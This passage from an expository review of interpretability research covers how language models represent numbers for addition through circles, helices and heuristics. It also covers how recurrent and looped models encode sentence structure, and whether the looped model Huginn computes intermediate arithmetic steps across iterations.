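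For 15 + 93, the long waves raise the scores of all numbers near 108. The short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period. These are the even numbers for period 2 and the numbers ending in 8 for period 10, so the period-10 wave is another form of the ten-mark clock. The short waves narrow the approximate range given by the long waves to the exact answer.

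Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out waves in different parts of the model, with the following effects on accuracy.

| Waves removed | From feed-forward layers | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The mistakes are more informative than the drop in accuracy, because almost any damage to a model lowers its accuracy. After long waves were filtered out of the feed-forward layers, the model's answers were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Filtering short waves out of attention instead made the answers wrong by less than 6. The explanation predicts both of these results.

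A model can add fairly well without circles. The team also trained a GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, and it reached 94.4 percent accuracy without developing strong short waves, though many answers were off by one. Circles mattered much more in a smaller GPT-2. It reached only 54 percent from random weights, but 100 percent when the team gave it a pretrained model's number vectors, which already contained the circles and were kept fixed.

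The team concluded that these circles come from pretraining on text, but *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also found them in some models trained only on addition. If a model splits long numbers into several tokens, it has to compute each output token modulo 1,000, and this wrap-around produces circles. If every number is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. The paper also found that number representations can look similar across models but function in fundamentally different ways.

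### One helix or many small rules?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, without training the models further. They describe the hidden state for a number a with nine quantities, which are a itself and the cosine and sine of its position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. When the circle has period 10, the height along the helix gives the number's size and the angle around it gives the last digit.

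In this account of GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

They tested the helix by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum, a′ + b, and replaced the hidden state at a′ with a reconstruction of the state for a different number, a. Patching in the real state for a raised the score of the answer a + b by 8.34 at the most effective layer. A reconstruction from the helix's nine quantities raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine PCA directions and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions harmed the model about as much as removing the whole state.

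A line would be too imprecise for addition. A line fits GPT-J's internal states for numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but using that line to add gives the right answer for less than 20 percent of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 percent of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that circles protect against small errors. Relative to the size of the shape, neighbouring digits on a ten-mark circle are much further apart than neighbouring numbers on a line from 0 to 99.

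However, they could not isolate the addition itself, the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The answer helix also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than PCA, so the hidden states must contain further structure used in these tasks.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) propose that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. They studied two Llama 3 models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They first found the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. When they held every other part at its average activity, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, as measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and late feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer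 were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem, and their small contributions add up until 158 has the highest score. The team matched 91 percent of the top neurons to at least one such pattern, but a match required only a 60 percent overlap between the problems that activate a neuron most and those that the pattern predicts.

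The helix and the bag of heuristics overlap. A neuron that responds to odd numbers follows a simple rule, and its response also has period 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has much the same function as the long waves in GPT-2-XL. The disagreement is about whether such pieces form a single organised method. There is strong evidence that the helix carries the two numbers in GPT-J, but nobody has isolated the addition step, so many separate rules could be performing it. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one of several methods, and they think Llama probably uses a modified one.

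Newer work strengthens the case for circles in Llama. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes probes that learned to find the circles from addition problems alone. The researchers then used these probes to change the number that a hidden state encodes while the model worked on problems about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, and the model's answers shifted toward the new number. Because the probes had never been trained on these problems, a chance fit is unlikely. The circles still had periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suggests that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition. An earlier study by Engels and others had found the days of the week arranged in a circle in a language model's states, but the model may not use that circle to calculate.

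Circles also complicate probing because they make some combinations of numbers easier to read than others. Merin took this into account when testing Ouro.

### A ring of numbers is not an orbit

In all these studies, researchers enter 0, 1, 2 and so on, record the hidden state at the same layer each time, and plot one point per number. A plot of an orbit instead shows one token in one text, with one point per iteration. A circle in one kind of plot doesn't imply a circle in the other.

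A looped model could have a ring without orbits if the states for the ten digits settled at fixed points that happened to lie on a circle. It could also have orbits without a ring if the state went around in the same way for every digit, in which case the motion would carry no information about which digit it was. Orbits can also occur without a number, as Huginn's did on "makes".

An orbit could still encode a number in its radius, its period or its phase (how far around the path the state is at a given iteration). Encoding it in the phase would be closest to the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found, because the states for different digits at the same iteration would form a ring.

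But phase, unlike radius and period, may depend on the random noise from which Huginn's loop starts. A loop can pull every run onto the same circular path but leave them at different points on it. If the noise determines the phase, the phase cannot reliably encode the number. Geiping and colleagues do not report whether the phases agree across different starts.

The turning itself could not do the addition in any simple way either. Suppose each iteration turned the state by 36°, or one mark on the ten-mark clock. Adding 5 would take five iterations, but in ordinary use Huginn runs the same number of iterations for every token. After 32 iterations, every state would have turned 1,152°, or three full turns plus 72°, so the loop would add 2 to every number. To add different numbers, the loop would have to turn the state by different amounts.

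### What would link an orbit to arithmetic?

One test would be to replace the 3 in "Claire makes a 3 egg omelet every morning" with other digits, run the loop from several random starts for each digit, and measure the phase, radius and period. These measurements would almost certainly differ somewhat between digits, because changing the digit changes the input the loop receives on every pass. A meaningful link would have to be regular, such as the phase advancing by the same angle each time the digit increases by one, and would have to hold in other questions too.

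The next step would be to change the orbit and check the answer. If the first test had shown where on the orbit the state for a 6 would be, a researcher could rotate the state for the 3 to that position and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 14, the correct answer for a 6-egg omelette. Rotating the state by the same angle in an unrelated plane would serve as a control. A simpler test, like the one Park and Rusch ran on their puzzle models, would be to hold the state at the centre of its orbit and check whether the answer is still 7. In either test, the researcher would probably have to repeat the change at every iteration, because the loop tends to return a displaced state to its usual path.

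Geiping and colleagues report no such measurements or interventions, and no later study appears to have run these tests on Huginn. It also seems unknown whether Huginn's states for different digits form a ring at a fixed iteration, though this would be easier to check.

### A looped transformer that adds modulo 23

Researchers have, however, traced arithmetic in a much smaller looped model. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on networks of equations in which some variables are given and the rest depend on other variables. For example, if x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₉₁ = 8, then x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22 and x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁ = 176, which is 15 modulo 23. A model gets credit only if it finds every variable's value. They trained on networks of up to 32 variables and tested on up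 to 128.

The looped model works through the equations one level at a time. Unlike Huginn's developers, its developers directly train it to produce the intermediate values. At iteration t, they penalise it for getting any value wrong that can be worked out within t steps. Also unlike Huginn, the model converts every hidden state after each iteration into a few discrete symbols, including a variable name and a value, and builds the next iteration's vectors from them. This prevents small errors from accumulating.

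With these features and training in error correction, the model solved nearly all test problems, even with 128 variables. Models that wrote out their steps became unreliable above about 40 variables.

Altabaa and colleagues analysed a version that had two layers in its recurrent block and was not trained to correct errors. They chose the best of several training runs. To trace the mechanism, they added an extra equation summing three variables to the end of each problem and followed what happened at the token for its result.

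1. Attention in the first layer copies the names of the three variables to that token.
2. Attention in the second layer uses the names to find the earlier equations that computed the variables, and copies their values.
3. The second layer's feed-forward network adds the three values modulo 23.

The evidence for the copying steps comes from controlled changes to the input. When the team changed only the name of the first variable, the output of two attention heads in the first layer changed, and the output of the others hardly did. Other groups of heads responded to the second and third variables. When the team changed only the values, a separate group of heads in the second layer responded to each variable.

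The vectors that arrive at the feed-forward network have a ring structure. The similarity between the vectors for two values depends on how far apart the values are around the cycle of 23, so 22 is as close to 0 as 1 is. The team ran all 23 × 23 × 23 combinations of values and used Fourier analysis to split the network's activity into waves. The waves with the same frequency for all three values grew stronger through the feed-forward network. These waves have the form cos(2πa(x+y+z)/23), where a is the frequency, so they depend only on the sum. For example, the values 7, 15 and 3 sum to 25, which is one full turn of 23 plus 2.

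This is weaker evidence for rotation than the ablations by Nanda and colleagues. If a model always gives the right sum, its output depends only on x + y + z, so those waves must dominate the output whatever method the model uses, even a lookup table. Their growth inside the feed-forward network shows where the model adds, and the ring of input vectors suggests how, but the team did not remove particular frequencies to check whether the model then gave wrong answers.

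They also looked for the source of the model's 40 errors in about 23,000 test problems with 128 variables. In nine cases, the first layer attended to the wrong token, and in one, the second layer failed to copy a value. They attributed the other 30 to the addition step because both copying steps had worked.

Extra iterations did not correct these mistakes. Once the model had run for as many iterations as an equation needed, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the right variables, and the model seemed to pass the existing value along unchanged. A larger version, with four layers in the block, did learn to correct errors when trained with some values deliberately corrupted.

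This looped model therefore seems to add using numbers arranged in a circle, without its states circling from one iteration to the next. It completes each sum within a single iteration and then keeps the result. If Huginn did arithmetic in the same way, its states should settle once they hold the value rather than keep circling.

### From small models to general ones

A small model trained for one task can prove that a mechanism is possible, and these studies show that transformers can learn to add by rotation. Such models also set a standard of evidence, because researchers can examine every part of them and check an explanation against the model's full behaviour.

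But they cannot show that a general language model uses the same mechanism. Modular addition is cyclic by definition, so it favours circles in a way that most text does not. The modulo-23 model was also trained directly on intermediate values, while Huginn was trained only to predict the next token. The results in *Convergent Evolution* show that small changes to tokens or optimisers can matter too. For instance, Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit as a separate token, must need further steps to combine digits into numbers. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models contain many more mechanisms.

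The results from GPT-J and Llama narrow this gap, since both models learned from general text and use circles when they add. It would not be surprising if Huginn's states for different digits also formed a ring. But GPT-J and Llama do not loop, so they provide no precedent for encoding a number in how a state moves between iterations.

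## Do recurrent networks represent sentence structure?

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. The verb comes four words after its subject and directly after a singular noun, "cabinet". A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would write "is". To choose "are", a model needs some record of which noun is the subject. Which noun is the subject depends on both word order and how the words group into phrases. Syntax is the system of rules for this grouping.

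"Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number (singular or plural). Sentences with attractors make good tests because a network that follows word order will choose a different verb form from one that follows sentence structure. Researchers were testing recurrent networks on these sentences long before Huginn existed, and they still know much more about the older networks than about looped models.

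### A sentence as a path through the hidden state

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from a small invented grammar. The grammar allowed clauses inside clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Each word entered the network as an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked "boys" as a noun or a plural.

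The network could not learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, so Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones to 25, 50 and then 75 percent. On new sentences, the trained network's predictions came close to the true probabilities, with an error of 0.177, compared with 1.92 for giving every word equal probability. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb. In a simple sentence, "chases" needs an object next, but here its object, "boys", has already appeared.

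Elman then used PCA to plot the hidden state after each word. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two paths stayed apart along the second PCA direction until the main verb, where they merged. Before that verb, the sentences differ only in their first word, so the gap must come from that word. It closed just when the network no longer needed the subject's number. But two sentences can't show whether the direction encodes "plural" in general or only the difference between "boy" and "boys".

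Two other directions, the first and the eleventh, seemed to encode nesting. When the network read a clause inside another clause, its hidden state followed the same path as for the main clause, but shifted to one side. Each further level of nesting shifted the path again. This encoding degraded after about three levels.

These plots resemble Huginn's, but each of Elman's points shows the state after a new word, while Huginn's orbits and sliders show the state changing on a single word. Elman's network also has to carry the subject's number in its state until the verb. A transformer can leave that information at the word "keys" and use attention to fetch it when it predicts the verb, so correct agreement does not show where a looped model stores the number.

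### Agreement in real sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement on real English. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units on 9 percent of the sentences to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and kept most of the rest for testing.

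The LSTM was wrong only 0.83 percent of the time, but that figure alone is weak evidence that it represents syntax. Most verbs are easy because the subject is close by, and a version that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong just 4.2 percent of the time.

The difference was much larger in sentences with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to between 5 and 7 percent, while the nouns-only version's rose to 46 percent. With four attractors, the error rate was 17.6 percent for the full network and up to 84 percent for nouns-only versions. The full network must therefore have been using the other words, which include markers of structure such as "of" and "that".

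The network relied heavily on words like "that" to recognize relative clauses. With one attractor, its error rate was 3.2 percent when there was no relative clause between the subject and the verb, 9.9 percent when there was one that began with such a word, and 25 percent when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

Linzen and colleagues also tracked the activity of individual units while the network read openings such as "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys". The next verb has to agree with "toy" in the first and with "boys" in the second. One unit kept the number of "toy" (singular or plural) throughout the "of" phrase, but reset at "that" and then followed the number of "boys". In a longer opening, "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the same unit gradually lost track of the clause, and the network predicted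 the wrong number. This is consistent with the network relying on the unit, but the team did not disable the unit to test this.

In all these tests, the network was trained on labels that marked each verb as singular or plural. When the team trained an LSTM to predict the next word instead, as language models do, its error rate rose to 6.78 percent, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. A Google language model with about a billion parameters chose the wrong verb form in 28.5 percent of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn this kind of syntax.

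Later results contradict that conclusion. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) used the same test and found that LSTMs do learn agreement if they have enough capacity. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the Google model had more than 300 times as many units as the small LSTM. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which BERT, a transformer that reads the words on both sides of a gap, was almost perfect even with several attractors. However, according to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models still tend to do worse when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb.

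### Two ways to solve nested arithmetic

Arithmetic with brackets is nested like the clauses of a sentence, and researchers can write down exactly what each method of solving it must remember. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used this to find out how a network solves such problems. They trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, simpler relatives of the LSTM, with only 15 hidden units. The networks read expressions such as (9 − (2 + 3)) one symbol at a time and output the result.

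Hupkes and colleagues considered two strategies for computing expressions such as 9 - (2 + 3). The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. It stores the 9, computes 2 + 3 = 5, and subtracts 5 from 9 when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and applies each number as soon as it arrives. Because the bracket follows a minus sign, it subtracts both 2 and 3.

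| After reading | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2, with 9 stored | 7 |
| 3 | 5, with 9 stored | 4 |
| final bracket | 4 | 4 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so accuracy cannot show which one the networks use. The team therefore trained probes to predict, from the network's state after each symbol, the quantities that each strategy would hold at that point. The results favoured something close to the cumulative strategy. This also fits how the networks handled expressions longer than those in training, where they got only slightly worse with length.

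Comparing two sets of predictions in this way is more informative than testing whether one probe succeeds. Searching for intermediate values can mislead. The value of the inner bracket, 5, never appears in the cumulative strategy, so a researcher who probed only for 5 and didn't find it might conclude that the network ignored the brackets, even though it had used them correctly.

The cumulative strategy still needs a memory for structure. In (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), the network has to add the 2, because its minus sign is inside a bracket that follows another minus sign. In (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)), it has to subtract the 2. So the network must store the signs outside every open bracket, but it doesn't need the brackets' values.

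### From reading the number to changing it

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Mario Giulianelli and others, including Hupkes and Zuidema, applied the same kind of probe to subject-verb agreement. They trained probes to read whether the subject was singular or plural from an LSTM language model's state as the model processed a sentence. They then shifted the state in the direction that brought the probe's output closer to the correct number. After this edit, the model chose the correct verb form more often.

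The direction the probe found therefore affects the choice of verb. The edit relied on knowing the right answer, so it does not by itself make the LSTM a better language model.

In 2019, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that two units in an LSTM language model carried most of the information about number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Ablating either unit damaged agreement across an attractor for the corresponding kind of subject. Linzen and colleagues had already seen units that appeared to track number, but had not tested them by ablation. Researchers have therefore both decoded number from the hidden state of LSTMs and changed the verb by intervening on that state.

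### Measuring a whole parse tree

Agreement involves only one pair of words, while a parse tree links all the words of a sentence. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) tested whether recurrent networks with several layers encode more of the tree. From the state at each word, the researchers predicted the word's part of speech and the labels of the three phrases directly above it in the tree. Deeper layers tended to encode higher levels of the tree best. In a looped model, larger phrases might similarly become readable at later iterations.

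John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a more direct method in 2019, the structural probe. Two words have a tree distance, the number of links on the path between them. In the parse that Linzen and colleagues use, "keys" links directly to "are", so their distance is 1. "Cabinet" connects to "are" only through "keys", so its distance is at least 2 even though it is the closer word in the sentence. The probe looks for a matrix B such that, for any two words i and j with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ,

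‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the tree distance between i and j.

The matrix keeps only some directions of the hidden state, and the formula squares the length of the difference between two words along them. Squaring makes it possible to match distances in a tree exactly. Suppose each link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and linked words are one unit apart. Two words three links apart then differ by one unit in each of three directions, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them.

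*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages the states of the tokens that make up each word, then trains a separate B for each layer to minimise the gap between the two kinds of distance in sentences with known parses. B has 64 rows, so it reduces each state to 64 numbers. Researchers then turn the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, and count how many links match the known parse.

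According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), Hewitt and Manning concluded that BERT represents syntax in a fairly small number of directions. Their method also works on recurrent networks, and they tested it on ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs.

The result depends partly on which grammatical scheme defines the trees. Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme, links both "keys" and "are" to "table", while its variant Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies links "keys" directly to "are". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* cites a study in which BERT and ELMo matched Universal Dependencies better than the variant in most languages. A model with a poor score might therefore still represent sentence structure, but differently from the chosen scheme.

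Distances also leave out part of the tree. They can show that "keys" and "are" are linked, but not that "keys" is the subject of "are". The polar probe, which Diego-Simón and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses both the length and the direction of the difference between two words' states. The length shows whether a link exists, and the direction shows its type and which word depends on which. The method compares words at a single layer, so its angles are unrelated to a state that circles over iterations.

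### Looped models on grammar tests

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) tested their looped model on subject-verb agreement, using the sentences from Linzen and colleagues. They trained it to predict the next word. One version used a fixed number of iterations, and another learned how many to use for each token. The table gives the percentage of verbs that each model got right.

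| Attractors | Best earlier LSTM | Standard transformer | Looped, fixed iterations | Looped, variable iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 1 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| All sentences | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

Dehghani and colleagues emphasise that their model's advantage grows with the number of attractors. The variable version's lead over the LSTM does grow, from 0.1 points to 6.5, but the lead over the standard transformer is already 2.1 points with no attractors and stays between 2.1 and 3.5 points throughout. If looping mainly helped the model work out which noun is the subject, the lead over the transformer should be largest on the sentences where that is hard. A general improvement in predicting verbs would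 explain the results just as well.

Two recent studies used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of similar sentences covering 12 grammatical phenomena, including agreement. In each pair, only one sentence is acceptable. A model passes if it gives that sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the benchmark because its template-generated sentences vary little and often have implausible meanings.

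Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, trained small models on 100 million words of text. A 12-layer model that ran its layers four times scored 76.2 percent on BLiMP, compared with 75.2 percent for the same model without the loop. With three training runs each, that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). A standard model with 48 separate layers, which does as much computation as the looped one, scored 70.8 percent.

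The looped model scored 5.4 points higher than the 48-layer model, but the 12-layer model without a loop also beat the 48-layer model by 4.4 points, so most of the gap comes from the deeper model doing badly. The 48-layer model had the lowest training loss and did worst on new captions, a sign that it overfitted the small dataset. The looped models also received the input again on every pass, so Hotta and colleagues could not separate the effect of repeating layers from that of re-injecting the input. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites work in which replacing separate layers with shared ones made word prediction worse at the same depth, so the looped model's advantage may not carry over to larger datasets.

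Fan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Looped GPT-BERT*, trained even smaller models on 7.5 million words, with objectives that combined next-word prediction and filling in missing words. With a training mix that favoured next-word prediction, a four-layer model scored 65.1 percent on BLiMP when it ran its layers once and 71.2 when it ran them three times. Running them six or twelve times brought no further gain, with scores of 70.5 and 71.2. A standard 12-layer model with more than twice as many parameters did about as well as the three-pass model, scoring 70.5.

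With an equal mix of the two objectives, the scores for one, three, six and twelve passes were 62.3, 64.5, 69.4 and 64.2. Fan and colleagues trained each model only once, and a rise of five points followed by a fall of five suggests much of the variation is noise. Because each number of passes used a separately trained model, the scores also do not show how a single model processes a sentence from one iteration to the next.

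### Probes of ALBERT

Researchers have probed the hidden states of one looped model, ALBERT, for syntax. Few people would call ALBERT looped, but this 2019 relative of BERT uses the same weights in every layer, so each layer is one more iteration of a one-layer block. Unlike Huginn, it reads the words on both sides of each position and gets its input only once.

*ALBERT* (2019) notes that another team's shared-layer model reached an equilibrium, while ALBERT's own states were "oscillating rather than converging". The paper does not connect the oscillation with grammar.

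ALBERT applies the same weights at every layer, so each layer is an iteration, and probing the layers shows how the state changes between iterations. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) trained linear probes on two syntactic and two semantic tasks at different stages of ALBERT's pretraining. Performance on all four tasks improved in a similar way. Early in pretraining, part-of-speech probes did worse on the later layers than on the earlier ones, but the later layers then improved. Because the weights are shared, the differences between layers must come from changes in the state.

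*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) compared ALBERT with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on tasks such as detecting two swapped words. ALBERT was significantly worse at detecting a word that did not belong in its sentence. The paper attributes this to ALBERT's shared weights. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways. *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (2020) also probed ALBERT layer by layer for knowledge of relative clauses.

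These probes show that grammatical information can be read from a state that passes through the same weights repeatedly. They are closer to the work of Hupkes and colleagues than to Lakretz and colleagues' work, since they read the states without changing them. ALBERT is also a poor stand-in for Huginn because it fills in missing words, runs a fixed number of iterations, and has access to the verb when it processes the subject.

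### The gap for Huginn and Ouro

No study appears to have tested Huginn or Ouro on agreement, parse trees, or pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, although researchers have studied syntax in ordinary language models in great detail. The review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) includes 147 studies that used probes.

The orbits at "makes" and "thinks" do not show that the model represents sentence structure. Geiping and colleagues describe these as words that determine the structure of the response, meaning how the model should organise its reply, which is different from the structure of a sentence. They did not vary the grammar to see whether the orbits changed. In the omelette question, "makes" is only the second word, so the sentence has hardly any structure at that point.

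The rarity of orbits is also evidence that they don't play a general role in syntax. Nearly every English sentence needs a verb that agrees with its subject, yet Blayney and colleagues found no orbits in the great majority of maths questions. Unless their algorithm missed many small orbits, Huginn must handle most agreement without them. It could still represent syntax in states that settle at a fixed point, but nobody has looked for it there.

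Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens and writes fluent English, so it very probably gets most verbs right. That alone wouldn't show that it represents sentence structure, because the nouns-only network got about 95 percent of verbs right with almost no syntax.

### An experiment that would settle it

The openings that Linzen and colleagues used to test their LSTM would also work well for testing Huginn. "The toy of the boys" and "The toys of the boys" differ in one word, which determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "The toy that the boys" and "The toys that the boys", the next verb is plural in both cases because it agrees with "boys". A model that only remembered the number of the first noun would wrongly predict a singular verb after "The toy that the boys". All four openings end in "the boys", so a comparison at "boys" involves the same token in the same position.

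1. Researchers would run Huginn with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 iterations and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", using many different nouns and several random starting states. They would do the same for Ouro with one to four loops. If the models already chose correctly after one iteration, they would not need the loop for this kind of syntax.
2. At "boys", a probe would try to read the number of the coming verb after each iteration. A structural probe, trained on ordinary parsed sentences, would measure how much of the tree is present at each iteration. *Derivational Probing* (2025) does this for the layers of standard models, scoring small phrases separately from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. Applied to Huginn, it could show whether the loop builds phrases first and then joins them, or begins with the main clause.
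3. Finally, researchers would change the number in the hidden state and check the verb.

The probes' scores on the loop's states would need to be compared with their scores on the prelude's output and on an untrained copy of Huginn. The prelude contains two layers with attention, so some syntax may already be present before the loop begins, and only an improvement over the prelude's output would be evidence that the loop adds any. The untrained copy would show how well the same probes score on states that reflect the words and their order but nothing learned.

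Good probe scores alone would not be enough to answer this question. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained syntax probes on a range of language models and found that a model's probe score does not predict its performance on BLiMP, even on the agreement items. This is one of several general weaknesses of probes, and it is why the third step matters most.

To test whether the model uses sentence structure, researchers could use activation patching on the part of the state that encodes number. Patching this part from the first noun in "The toys of the boys" into the first noun in "The toy of the boys" should change the next verb from "is" to "are". The same patch in "The toy that the boys" should leave the next verb unchanged, because that verb agrees with "boys". If the patch changed the verb in both, the model would be following the first noun rather than the structure. Huginn's loop receives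 the original word again on every pass, which might undo a single patch, so researchers would have to repeat the patch at each later iteration or also patch the prelude's output.

Varying the iteration at which the patch begins would show when the loop uses the grammatical number. If patches at the first noun worked when they began by iteration 4 but had no effect when they began at iteration 8, the model would have copied the number to later tokens between those iterations. A patch at "boys" should start to work at about the same time. If the patch worked at neither position, the number might be stored at another token, such as "of" or "the", which the researchers could test in the same way.

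## Can the steps of a calculation be read from the loop?

Researchers have looked for the steps of a calculation in Huginn, but not for sentence structure. If the model solves 2 × 3 + 1 in stages, it must compute 6 before adding 1. A lens applied after each iteration should then rank 6 near the top of the vocabulary at first, and 7 above it later.

Lu and colleagues tested this prediction on 2,000 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", each with three one-digit numbers. To stop Huginn from writing out its steps, they told it to return only the final answer and gave it four solved examples. With 16 iterations, it answered 19 percent correctly. For the main analysis, they kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate value and answer were different single digits.

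At the last token of the prompt, Lu and colleagues recorded the ranks of the intermediate value, the answer and, as a baseline, the word "the". Both digits rose quickly in the first few iterations. The answer ranked above the intermediate value, the opposite of the predicted order, but the two swapped places around the sixth iteration in most questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model could be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate value, but they left this for later work. They found little evidence of stepwise reasoning but did not rule it out.

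"The" is a weak baseline. All four examples in the prompt have one-digit answers, so any digit should soon outrank "the", whether or not the model has calculated it. In the sample outputs that Lu and colleagues print, the five top-ranked tokens after 16 iterations are nearly all digits, and with so many ranked close together, a small change in scores could make two of them swap. A digit that was neither in the question nor a result would have been a better comparison. Some of the 67 correct answers may also be guesses, since a random digit would be right about one time in ten on these questions.

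### Two lenses that disagree

The result also depends on the combination of lens and layer. The table shows the top five tokens that Lu and colleagues decoded for one question at the sixteenth iteration. Each row gives two decodings of a single hidden state.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
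| Fourth layer of the block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 questions. After the fourth layer, nearly all the coda lens's top tokens were numbers or minus signs, but almost none of the logit lens's were. After the first two layers, the logit lens gave numbers instead.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes to both the coda and the next iteration. Another likely reason is that the coda was trained only on fourth-layer states. When the coda decodes a first-layer state as "clarification", the word may come from the mismatch between that state and the coda's training rather than from anything in the state. Each of the four layers also settles at its own fixed point, so there is little reason to expect one decoder to work for all of them.

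The disagreement may depend on the text. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn in ordinary chat exchanges and averaged over all positions. The probability of the word that Huginn went on to write was highest after the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues had found nonsense, though it was still under 5 percent.

For the 67 questions, Lu and colleagues used the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth, because these combinations agreed best with the model's final prediction. This is a sensible way to avoid nonsensical readings, but it could favour the final answer over the intermediate value. The other layers showed no stepwise pattern either.

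### More iterations, few more correct answers

If the loop replaced written steps, the model's accuracy without them should keep rising as it runs more iterations. Lu and colleagues tested this on the GSM8K word problems.

| Iterations | Written steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 3.11% |
| 8 | No | 4.47% |
| 16 | No | 4.78% |
| 32 | No | 4.93% |
| 64 | No | 4.70% |
| 128 | No | 4.93% |
| 256 | No | 4.62% |
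| 64 | Yes | 24.87% strict, 38.13% flexible |

Strict scoring accepts only answers in a set format, while flexible scoring also accepts other forms. Both gave the same figures when Huginn answered directly.

Going from 4 to 32 iterations raised the number of correct answers from 41 to 65 out of 1,319. Further iterations added nothing.

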